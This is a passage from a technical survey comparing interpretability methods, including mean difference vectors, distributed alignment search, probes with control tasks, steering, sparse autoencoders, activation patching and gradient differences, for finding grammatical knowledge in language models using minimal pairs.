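| Whole activation | 4.23 | 4.29 | 4.91 | 6.27 |

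The difference of means is the mean difference vector for these pairs. On the author task, intervening on it multiplied the odds by about 47 on average (e^3.86), and the log odds-ratio was 79% of that from intervening on the whole activation. So the model uses this direction, or something close to it, to choose the verb. The random direction is a weak comparison, for the reason given above, but the whole activation is a useful upper reference point.

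The mean difference vector's share of the effect varies a lot between tasks. For "ever" after a negative subject, the vector had the same effect as the whole activation, about 7. For sentences like "What the young man did was make …", its effect was 1.62, against 6.04 for the whole activation, so most of what the model uses there lies outside the vector.

### Distributed alignment search and arbitrary labels

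To find its direction, distributed alignment search (DAS) starts with a random vector, performs swaps along it and measures how probable the source's next word becomes. It then adjusts the vector to raise that probability, without changing the model. Arora and colleagues repeated this for 100 steps. The other methods use only the activations and the two class labels, so they have no information about which directions affect the output.

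DAS had by far the largest effect, but its size is suspicious. DAS copied a single component and had an average effect of 10.74, while copying the whole activation had an average effect of 4.23. Copying the whole activation supplies everything the source sentence would have provided at that token, so DAS pushed the predictions further than the source sentence would have.

DAS also produced effects in models that could not do the task. The smallest Pythia model scored 38% on one of the "ever" tasks, which is worse than guessing. Copying the whole activation had an effect of only 0.10 there, but DAS had an effect of 5.50. DAS even produced effects in a model with random weights.

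To correct for this, Arora and colleagues replaced the two correct answers with arbitrary words, "dog" for singular subjects and "give" for plural ones. A model should have no existing connection between these words and subject number, so a method that succeeds must be creating the connection itself. Selectivity is the method's effect with the real words minus its effect with the arbitrary ones.

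The ranking changes because only DAS can adapt to the new words. The probe and the difference of means depend on how the sentences are grouped, which doesn't change, so they give the same directions as before. DAS trains a new direction that makes the model output "dog" or "give". Its scores imply an average effect of at least 7.4 on the arbitrary words, about twice the probe's effect on the real ones. The probe's selectivity is higher than its original effect because its swaps sometimes moved the odds of "dog" and "give" the wrong way, and subtracting a negative number raises the score.

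After the correction, the linear probe ranks first, and DAS is only slightly ahead of the difference of means. In the models with at least 1.4 billion parameters, DAS is the least selective of the three methods. Some DAS directions may still be genuine, but a large DAS effect alone is poor evidence that the model had been using the direction.

### Later tests of trained directions

*MIB* (2025), a general benchmark for interpretability methods, cites CausalGym, but the follow-ups that deal most directly with grammar came in 2026. Kumon and Yanaka tested whether DAS directions work on sentences with a different vocabulary and a different template. In Pythia-1B the directions often failed, while copying whole activations gave consistent results on both sets. DAS did better when applied to the output of single attention heads.

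Kumon and Yanaka also checked their findings on sentences other than their own. They took the three attention heads that mattered most for filler-gap sentences and multiplied their output by up to 1.5. Accuracy generally rose or stayed the same on BLiMP's filler-gap paradigms, and it rose on subject-verb agreement across an intervening phrase, so the heads may help with long-distance relations in general.

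In *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) extended the DAS test to 15 languages and four models. For number agreement, pronoun gender and filler-gap sentences, they trained a direction in one language and used it for swaps in another. The directions worked significantly better across languages than on two controls, one with arbitrary ungrammatical answers and one with a different construction. Transfer was stronger between languages with similar syntax.

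The two studies changed different things when testing how well DAS directions generalize, so their results don't necessarily conflict. Boguraev and colleagues also tried new answer words, and the directions mostly still worked, but they kept the sentence before the answer the same. Their templates in different languages are close translations of one another. Kumon and Yanaka changed both the vocabulary and the template within English. A DAS direction might work on a translated template and still fail on a new one, so directions that transfer across languages still need to be tested on a new template.

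### Adding a direction from violation pairs

All of these swaps use alternation pairs, so they don't show whether a direction for grammaticality has any effect. In *The Score Is Not the Structure*, Rahbar (2026) tested this with violation pairs for subject-verb agreement in 17 languages. He fitted a linear probe at the verb, in the middle layer of the multilingual model XGLM-1.7B. Then he added the probe's direction to the activations and measured the log probability of the grammatical sentence minus that of the ungrammatical one.

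A language's own direction raised this margin by 6.21 more than random directions of the same size did, which makes the ratio of the two probabilities about 500 times larger. The effect was positive in 16 of the 17 languages. Directions from other languages also raised the margin, by an average of 2.85 more than random directions did. Rahbar found no reliable tendency for this advantage to be smaller between less similar languages when he treated the 17 languages, rather than their 272 pairings, as the independent units.

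This is the most direct evidence that a direction from violation pairs can change a model's grammatical preferences. In Hindi, Urdu, Turkish and Arabic, the probes did no better than chance on new sentences from their own language, yet at least three of these four languages must be among the 16 with a positive effect. So adding a direction can strengthen the preference for grammatical sentences even when the direction doesn't separate them from ungrammatical ones.

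One possible explanation is that Rahbar fitted the steering probes to all of a language's pairs, probably including the ones he then steered. The transfer between languages avoids this overlap. Another possible explanation is that the direction mostly encodes the verb ending, which could happen if most subjects in a dataset are singular. Adding the direction would then favour the correct verb in most pairs. Measuring the effect separately for singular and plural subjects would settle this, because a true agreement direction should help both, while a verb-ending direction should help one and harm the other.

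### A distinction that steering did not change

*Encoded but Not Decoded* (Lu, Wang and Huang, 2026) studied pairs such as "John told Mary to leave" and "John promised Mary to leave". Mary is the one to leave in the first sentence and John in the second. The paper's 48 items cover English, Chinese and German. Qwen3-0.6B Instruct answered only 25% of the questions about "promised" sentences correctly, although a probe could recover the right person from the model's activations for 90% of them.

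They then added a direction at the layer where the probe had worked best, trying both the probe's own direction and the difference between the class averages, at strengths from −5 to 5. This corrected none of the 18 wrong answers they tested and made none of the 14 right answers wrong. The answers' scores moved at strengths of 3 and above, but only towards whichever option the disturbance happened to favour.

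Copying whole activations from another item did change the answers. Lu and colleagues compared copies from items the model had answered correctly with copies from items it had answered wrongly. The correct items' advantage peaked at 37 percentage points at layer 26, ten layers after the probe's best layer. Qwen3-14B Instruct showed a similar delay. In two base models, which were not trained to follow instructions, copying worked best at the probe's best layer or just after it. They conclude that the model does not use the direction the probe reads to answer.

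The null result is weaker evidence than it seems, because zero changes in 18 items is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 15%. The researchers also added the direction at the probe's layer, although their own copying experiment suggests that a later layer would have been better.

The direction may also have encoded the wrong thing. When Lu and colleagues tested the probes on main verbs missing from the training data, accuracy on "promised"-type sentences fell by at least 30 percentage points in all the smaller models, including this one. The probe had apparently learned to recognise particular verbs, so adding more of "promised" to an activation may not give the model information about who is leaving. Repeating the steering test in the 14-billion-parameter model would be more informative, because accuracy there barely fell on unfamiliar verbs.

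### Steering pronunciation in Chinese

In *Phonological Knowledge of Chinese Characters in Language Models*, Ji, Hu and Hu (2026) built steering vectors from minimal pairs in the original, phonological sense. A Mandarin syllable has an initial consonant, a final (the rest of its sounds) and a tone. They paired characters whose pronunciations differ in only one of these, such as *jí* and *lí*, and averaged the differences between their activations.

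For example, one prompt asked Qwen2.5-7B for a character with the same initial as *jí*. The researchers added the vector from j to l to the activation of the character in the prompt, then measured the total probability of characters starting with l minus that of characters starting with j. They tested 82 such changes in initial, final or tone. The table gives the average difference at the most effective strength.

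| Where they added the vector | Initial | Final | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first layer | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Layer 8 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| Layer 13 | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| Layer 20 | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| Layer 24 | −0.40 | −0.38 | −0.27 |

The strengths Ji and colleagues tried start from zero, so the best score at any layer can't be lower than the score without steering. The negative values at layer 24, which they describe as a reversal, therefore show that the unsteered model preferred the original class by at least 0.40 for initials and 0.27 for tones. Steering at layer 8 must then have changed the difference by at least 0.93 for initials, 0.78 for finals and 0.39 for tones. These effects are larger than the scores in the table, although tone is still the weakest.

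A probe can recover information that the model has trouble using. For example, a probe could recover tone well even before the first layer, but when the model had to choose between a true homophone and a character that differed only in tone, it was right just 54.7% of the time.

For six changes of initial, adding the vector also raised the probability of between 76% and 85% of the target-class characters that had not been used to compute it. The study reports no control with random directions. A random vector seems unlikely to promote the target class so often, but the added vectors were large. At layer 8, the new initial became more probable than the old one only when the added vector was about 40% as long as the activation.

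### Explaining a null result

Interventions may fail most often because they are made in the wrong place. CausalGym includes sentences like "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed", followed by "any". In Pythia-1B, information about the negative subject moves from token to token, affecting the prediction through "that" in early layers, "has" in middle layers and "landed" in later ones. Earlier in training the model had fewer of these intermediate steps, so the right place can differ even between checkpoints of the same model. A researcher needs to try every layer and several tokens before concluding that a direction has no effect, and should confirm the best place on new sentences.

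When information is distributed across several components, removing one direction can also have no effect even if the model uses it. Suppose two components each carry the subject's number with a value of 1, and the later layers respond to their sum, up to a maximum of 1. Removing either component doesn't change the response, but removing both eliminates it. Srivastav's results somewhat resemble this example. Steering changed Chinese output to English at many layers, but removing the same direction made little difference in early and middle layers. Removal greatly reduced the share of Chinese characters only at the last layer, from 0.890 to 0.176. He therefore doesn't claim that the direction is necessary for the choice of language.

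Adding a direction can also fail if the model distributes the information across several components and later layers respond only when those components change together. That would fit Lu and colleagues' finding that intervening on whole activations changed the answers but intervening on one direction did not. Swapping two directions, then five, then twenty would show how many must change to affect the answers.

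Some directions may reflect an error without influencing the next word. After "\*The dog bark.", the agreement error hardly narrows what the next sentence could be about. A vector computed at the full stop might therefore separate this sentence perfectly from "The dog barks." and still have no effect on the next-word prediction. It could affect later predictions, however, because text with one mistake is likely to contain others. A researcher could test this by adding the vector and checking whether agreement errors become more probable later in the text.

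Finally, later layers may compensate for the intervention. If it removes the subject's number at one token, an attention head in the next layer can copy the number again from "author". To test for this, a researcher can measure whether the component returns after its removal, and then remove it again at every later layer. The researcher can also compare the updates those layers make with their updates in a run without the intervention. If the updates are the same, the information was already present elsewhere, but if they change to restore the missing component, the model is compensating.

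## How the method compares with other ways of finding linguistic information

Several other methods start from the same minimal pairs. A researcher can train a classifier on the sentences, score the model's neurons one at a time, break the activations down into learned components, copy activations between the two sentences in a pair, or compare the training signals those two sentences produce. These methods test different things, so their results can differ without contradicting each other.

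### Trained linear probes

A linear probe gives an activation h the score w · h + b and classifies the sentence as grammatical if the score is above zero. A mass-mean probe uses the mean difference vector as w. Logistic regression, the most common alternative, adjusts w and b to make the correct labels as probable as possible, where:

P(grammatical) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

The trained weights can point in quite a different direction from d, the difference between the class averages. If both classes follow a normal distribution with the same covariance matrix Σ, the best weights are proportional to Σ⁻¹d, which reduces the weight on entries that vary a lot for other reasons.

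For example, suppose d is (1, 1) and the two entries vary independently with variances 9 and 1. The best weights, (1/9, 1), classify about 70% of sentences correctly, compared with 62% for the mean difference.

A probe's weights can even be large for entries where the classes do not differ. Suppose the first entry of the activation contains the response to an error plus a contribution from the topic, and the second contains only the topic's contribution. The mean difference between the classes is (1, 0), but the best weights are proportional to (1, −1), because subtracting the second entry removes the topic from the first. The probe can therefore remove the topic's contribution using a single sentence, as subtracting activations does using a minimal pair. But its weights do not show how an error changes the activation, and adding (1, −1) to an activation would also alter the topic.

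### Control tasks

Probes can also overfit their training examples. With 4,096 entries per activation, a linear probe can fit almost any labelling of up to 4,097 sentences, and a BLiMP paradigm has only 2,000. Testing on new sentences helps, but a probe can still score well on them by relying on words that appeared in training.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They trained probes to label words by part of speech, using activations from ELMo, an older language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising each word's label. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

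| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network is barely more accurate than the linear probe on the real labels, but it memorises far better, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Selectivity also affects comparisons between layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest the probes may be more accurate on the first layer simply because it makes the word easier to identify.

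*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need a baseline but criticises using the control task as one. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same label. The best strategy is therefore pure memorisation, which makes the control task unlike any real linguistic task.

Mean difference vectors involve no training, but they need a control too, because averaging does not prevent memorisation. If 1,000 words have unrelated random vectors of 4,096 entries, and a researcher randomly gives half of the words one label and half the other, the difference between the two averages contains a little of every word's vector. That is enough to classify about 98% of the words correctly. Real activations have more in common than random vectors, so the figure for them would be lower.

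A control task would expose a probe that had only learned that "gone" is always wrong, because that probe could learn random labels for the same verb forms just as well. Like Li and Kim's shuffled labels, though, the control task would not expose a probe that detected sentence length. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, therefore goes too far in treating high selectivity as a sign that the model encodes the property.

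A better control preserves the relationship between the labels and the suspected confound. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes whose labels depended partly on how early an activation came in a chain of reasoning. The researchers shuffled the labels only among activations at the same position, so a probe that detected only position would do equally well on the shuffled labels. A study of grammar could shuffle labels only among sentences of the same length or with the same edited word.

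Sentences that belong to several pairs are also a problem, because they may appear in both a probe's training data and its test data. *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (2024) tests for this with a control that replaces each sentence's activation with a random vector, using the same vector whenever the sentence recurs. Any success with these vectors must come from recognising individual sentences.

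### A probe trained on random errors

Wang and colleagues trained a logistic regression probe to distinguish original sentences from corrupted versions, without using BLiMP's templates. They took 50,000 sentences from newspaper text and books and corrupted them by inserting one to five random words, deleting one to five words or shuffling five consecutive words. In a sample they checked with another language model, about 94% of the corrupted sentences were ungrammatical. Insertions lengthen sentences about as much as deletions shorten them, so length alone would not have helped a linear probe much.

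They compared the probe's scores with the average log probability per token in six models. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for Llama-3.1-8B, and every row uses the same probe, trained only on English. CoLA consists of examples from linguistics publications, and SyntaxGym is a collection of syntactic tests.

| Test | Measure | Probability | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, BLiMP | Pairs ranked correctly | 78% | 84–85% |
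| English, BLiMP | AUROC | 0.60–0.61 | 0.76 |
| English, CoLA | AUROC | 0.68–0.70 | 0.81–0.82 |
| English, SyntaxGym | AUROC | 0.51–0.55 | 0.61–0.66 |
| Swedish | AUROC | 0.64–0.66 | 0.73–0.75 |
| Dutch | Pairs ranked correctly | 84–85% | 76–77% |
| Dutch | AUROC | 0.61–0.63 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Italian | AUROC | 0.60–0.63 | 0.64–0.67 |
| Russian | AUROC | 0.45–0.47 | 0.56–0.58 |
| Japanese | AUROC | 0.57–0.61 | 0.61–0.64 |
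| Chinese | Pairs ranked correctly | 65–66% | 68–69% |
| Chinese | AUROC | 0.56–0.57 | 0.60 |

On BLiMP, the probe's advantage is clearest in the AUROC, which compares sentences from different minimal pairs. In these comparisons, differences in what the sentences say outweigh the effect of grammaticality on their probabilities, as Hu and colleagues' argument predicts. The same differences affect the probe less.

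Probability still did better than the probe on some phenomena. Across the six models, it ranked 98–99% of anaphor agreement pairs correctly, against 90–98% for the probe, and 82–89% of ellipsis pairs, against 71–78%. The probe did much better on NPI licensing, with 80–91% correct against 67–72% for probability.

Random insertions, deletions and shuffles rarely look like the errors in BLiMP, so this transfer is good evidence for a response to ungrammaticality in general. Transfer also worked in the other direction. Probes that Wang and colleagues trained on BLiMP separated the original sentences from the corrupted ones with an AUROC of 0.97 or 0.98.

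The results in other languages are more modest. The models' probabilities ranked Dutch pairs better than the probe did in all four models tested. For Russian, the probabilities were slightly worse than chance, so outperforming them is weak evidence for the probe. Probes trained on other languages also transferred less well than the English one, perhaps because English dominates the models' training data.

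The probe seems to measure something other than probability. On BLiMP, its scores had a rank correlation of only 0.23 to 0.31 with log probability, and adding log probability as an input did not consistently improve results. A separate regression on the last token's activation explained 51% to 68% of the variation in log probability, so the activations did contain this information.

The probe is less sensitive to plausibility than probability is, as its weaker results on plausibility pairs such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle" show, but it may still be somewhat sensitive.

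Wang and colleagues also tested how many neurons (single entries of an activation) the probe needs. They used a penalty that pushes most weights to zero, and probes with only about ten neurons still worked well. Random sets of neurons also did better than one might expect, although the selected neurons had a clear advantage when the sets were very small. A probe that succeeds with ten neurons therefore does not show that the model represents grammaticality only in those neurons.

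### Probing layer by layer

He, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding Probing*, had earlier trained logistic regression classifiers to tell grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, one for each of BLiMP's 67 paradigms at each of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers. They used activations at the last token and scored the classifiers by F1, which combines the share of a class that a classifier finds with how often its labels for that class are correct. A perfect classifier has an F1 of 1.

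They also trained the same kind of classifier on GloVe vectors, averaged over the words in each sentence. GloVe gives each word the same vector in every context, so the average contains no information about word order or how the words fit together. The classifier still scored above 0.9 on 26 of BLiMP's 67 paradigms, which means that the choice of words is almost enough to determine the answer in those paradigms.

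He and colleagues report that GloVe did well on ellipsis. This is puzzling because the two sentences in their example pair contain the same words in a different order, so their average word vectors should be identical. The score may come from pairs with different words, or the software may have treated a word with a full stop attached as a different word.

For the other 41 paradigms, He and colleagues counted how many layers GPT-2 XL needed to reach 99% of its best score. The average was about 14 for syntax, 16 for word forms and 20 for rules that involve both syntax and meaning. Paradigms with more complex sentences generally needed more layers (r = 0.58). These counts may partly reflect how many layers information takes to reach the last token, because the error could be detectable at an earlier token several layers sooner.

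### Scoring one neuron at a time

*Neuron-Level Linguistic Selectivity in LLMs via Minimal Pairs* (2025) describes a method that doesn't use a classifier. It records each neuron's last-token values for the acceptable and unacceptable sentences, then uses a correlation-based score to measure how reliably the neuron distinguishes them. Averaging these scores within each layer shows where a distinction is strongest.

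In Qwen3, the scores peaked in early layers for syntax and word forms, and in middle to late layers for rules that involve meaning and for conceptual knowledge. This roughly matches the order He and colleagues found in GPT-2 XL, which is reassuring because the two methods have different weaknesses.

Each entry of the mean difference vector is one neuron's average change within the pairs. Scoring each neuron also shows how consistent that change is, but it can miss a signal spread thinly over many neurons. The method avoids only the problems that training causes, so a neuron that responds to the word "herself" can still have a high score on anaphor agreement. A difference vector can be misleading there for the same reason.

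### Sparse autoencoders

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. The sparse autoencoders mentioned earlier try to separate these by writing each activation as a sum of learned vectors, usually called features:

h = b + f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + error

Here b is a fixed vector, each v is one feature's direction and each f measures how active that feature is. Training keeps most features at zero for any one token. It uses ordinary text without grammatical labels, so a researcher doesn't have to decide in advance what to look for.

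The formula also breaks down the difference vector of a minimal pair. Subtracting one activation from the other cancels the fixed vector and leaves the sum of each feature's direction multiplied by the change in that feature's activity, plus the change in the error. This could show whether a difference vector consists mostly of one feature, such as a feature for plural verbs.

To choose which features to remove from their models (GPT-2 small, three Gemma 3 models and two Qwen3.5 models), Hardy and Padó scored each feature by its average activity in ungrammatical sentences minus its average activity in grammatical ones. These scores form a mean difference vector with its sign reversed, computed on features instead of neurons. They set the highest-scoring features to zero at each of four layers and compared the result with removing random features. They had three criteria:

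1. Ungrammatical sentences become more probable.
2. The probability of grammatical sentences hardly changes.
3. The removal favours ungrammatical sentences over grammatical ones.

The table shows how many of the 13 phenomena met each criterion, including its statistical test.

| Criterion | GPT-2 | Gemma 270M | Gemma 1B | Gemma 4B | Qwen 2B | Qwen 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 13 | 13 | 8 | 10 | 6 |
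| 2 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| All three at one layer | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third criterion requires the model to prefer the ungrammatical sentences, on average, after the features are removed. Hardy and Padó's formula compares the probabilities of the two sentences after the removal, not how much each one changed. Determiner-noun agreement in GPT-2 therefore failed, even though removing the features raised the log probability of ungrammatical sentences by 0.185 and that of grammatical ones by only 0.046. The criterion was much easier to meet for NPI licensing, because the ungrammatical sentences already had the higher average log probability after random features were removed.

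The second criterion can also fail because of a tiny effect. The rise of 0.046 was within the permitted limit of 0.05, but it differed significantly from the rise of 0.018 for random features. With hundreds of pairs or more, a significance test can detect differences too small to matter.

So the table probably understates how selective some of the features are. But for subject-verb agreement, removal raised both kinds of sentence almost equally, by 0.263 and 0.229, which is unexpected for a detector of agreement errors.

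Other studies have had more success finding grammatical features. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on the middle layer of Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B. They trained probes for properties such as number, gender and tense in 23 languages, then found the 32 features with the most influence on each probe. Up to half of these features for a given property were the same in different languages. One feature was among the most influential for gender in all 15 languages that mark it.

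Removing every feature shared by at least two languages reduced the probes' average performance in Llama to 61%, which Brinkmann and colleagues describe as near chance. They also adjusted single features while the model translated sentences, which often changed the number, gender or tense of the translation and rarely affected the other properties. But they had to set the features to values well outside their normal range, which sometimes produced nonsense. Some features that strongly influenced a probe also had little effect on the text.

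*LinguaLens* (Jing, Yao and colleagues, 2025) also used sparse autoencoders to find linguistic features, covering word forms, syntax and language use in context.

These results are compatible with Hardy and Padó's. Brinkmann and colleagues studied properties that grammatical sentences have, such as a plural subject or a past-tense verb. In the earlier agreement example, these correspond to s and v, the vectors for the subject's number and the verb form. Hardy and Padó looked for g, the model's response when the two don't match. A model could have clear features for singular and plural without having a feature for a mismatch between subject and verb.

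### Difference of means against sparse features

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared several methods on 500 concepts in two Gemma 2 models. For each concept, they used 72 texts that expressed it and 72 that did not. They measured how well each method detected the concept in new texts (AUROC) and how well it steered the model to write about the concept. Another language model rated the steered text from 0 to 2, partly on whether it was fluent and followed the instructions.

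| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Logistic regression probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Sparse feature, matched by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse feature, chosen with labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |
| Asking the model in a prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |

Much of the sparse features' poor detection result comes from how Wu and colleagues chose them. They chose each feature by its automatically written description, which may have been wrong or too narrow. Using labelled texts to choose the feature instead raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but did not improve steering.

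The probe was as good as the difference of means at detecting concepts but less than half as good at steering. This would be expected if some of the probe's weights cancel noise. CausalGym, which swapped values between closely matched sentences, ranked the probe slightly ahead, so which method does better may depend on the kind of intervention.

These results do not transfer directly to grammar. Most of the concepts were topics or kinds of content, the texts were not minimal pairs, and simple word counts detected the concepts almost as well as the best methods did. A balanced set of agreement sentences, where word counts are useless, would be a much harder test for all the methods.

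### Activation patching

Kumon and Yanaka used activation patching to look for shared mechanisms. In this method, researchers replace the output of one part of the model with its value from the other sentence of a pair and measure how the prediction changes. The part might be a whole activation, an attention head or an MLP block, which is the part of a layer that processes each token separately.

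Replacing a whole activation is the same as adding the pair's difference vector. Because the activation is a running total, we can also write a difference vector as a sum of contributions from the parts of the model:

Δz = Δ(input vector) + Σ Δ(attention outputs) + Σ Δ(MLP outputs)

The sums include all layers up to the one where the researcher reads the activations. They show which heads produced a difference vector, while patching shows which of those heads affect the output.

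Patching every part separately takes many runs. Attribution patching, which Brinkmann and colleagues used in a refined form, estimates all the effects at once:

estimated effect ≈ gradient · Δz

The gradient measures how sensitive the prediction is to a small change in each entry of the activation. If Δz is (3, 0.5) and the gradient is (0, 2), the estimated effect is 1. All of that effect comes from the second entry of Δz, even though the first is six times as large.

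Kumon and Yanaka used activation patching on pairs such as "The man knows who the teacher liked" and "The man knows that the teacher liked". The first can end there, but the second needs an object such as "her". In Pythia-1B, all seven filler-gap constructions shared three attention heads, two in layer 7 and one in layer 9. Earlier layers had already processed "who", and later MLP blocks turned the information into a prediction.

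In the control sentences, the model had to recall that Paris is the capital of France. The linked words were about as far apart as in the filler-gap sentences, but different parts of the model were important, so distance alone does not explain the filler-gap result. Larger Pythia models and two Gemma 3 models also had a shared mechanism. The pattern in Pythia-1B appeared in naturally occurring sentences too.

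For NPI licensing, Kumon and Yanaka used a different measure, comparing the probability of "any" in contexts that license it and contexts that don't. They didn't compare "any" with "some" because "some" is possible in both contexts, so the choice between the two words reflects more than the licensing rule. Information about "No" in "No student" reached the last token in relatively early layers, while conditionals and superlatives depended on different heads and MLP blocks. A mean difference vector averaged over all these contexts could hide these differences.

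Patching provides causal evidence, which a difference vector alone does not. But it copies everything the patched part of the model contributes, so it can show that an attention head is important without showing what information the head carries. It also requires a clear prediction to measure, so it is awkward to use for errors at the end of a sentence.

### Gradient differences

Weber and colleagues (2024), whose work Zhou and colleagues cite, contrast the training signals from two sentences instead of their activations. The training signal is the gradient of a sentence's log probability, which shows how that probability would respond to a small change in each of the model's parameters. In its simplest form, the contrast is:

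G = ∇ log P(grammatical sentence) − ∇ log P(ungrammatical sentence)

The contributions of the words before the edit cancel exactly, leaving the change in parameters that would most quickly strengthen the model's preference for the grammatical sentence.

Gradient differences can be used to estimate whether learning one rule would help with another. A small training step of size η along the gradient difference for agreement changes the model's preference on an island pair by about η times the dot product of the two gradient differences. If the dot product is positive, training on agreement should help with islands. Activation differences can't be used to estimate this, because similar activations can come from different parameters.

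A gradient difference has one entry per parameter, or about a billion in Pythia-1B, compared with 2,048 for an activation. Like difference vectors, gradient differences can be similar just because two pairs swap the same words.

### Choosing a method

| Method | Labels needed | Training | Result for each pair | Causal evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference vector | Which sentence is grammatical | None | A vector | Only with an intervention | Keeps anything that always accompanies the error |
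| Trained linear probe | Which sentence is grammatical | A classifier | Two scores | Only with an intervention | Can use any cue that separates the sentences |
| Single-neuron score | Which sentence is grammatical | None | A change in each neuron | Only with an intervention | Misses signals spread over many neurons |
| Sparse autoencoder | None for training, some for choosing features | A large network | A change in each feature | Only with an intervention | May miss, split or merge the relevant features |
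| Activation patching | The expected next word | None | An effect on the prediction | Yes | Shows which part matters but not what it represents |
| Gradient difference | Which sentence is grammatical | None | One entry per parameter | Predicts the effect of a small training step | Describes learning more than current use |

Difference vectors are the natural choice for testing whether different violations of a rule change the model in the same way, because they give a separate vector for every pair. A trained probe is better for detecting whether information about grammar is present at all, especially if the response to an error varies in direction or differences between topics hide that response. The probe should come with a control task and a test on sentences from another source.

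Activation patching is the most direct way to find where a model processes a rule. Sparse autoencoders are most useful when the researcher does not know which properties are relevant, or wants to know what a difference vector consists of. Gradient differences are better suited than activation-only methods to studying how rules help or hinder one another during training.

Combining methods can also avoid some of their weaknesses. In a study of subject-verb agreement, for example, researchers could use patching to find the layer and token at which the subject's number begins to affect the verb. They could then compare difference vectors from that position to see whether singular and plural subjects, or nearby and distant ones, lead to the same change.
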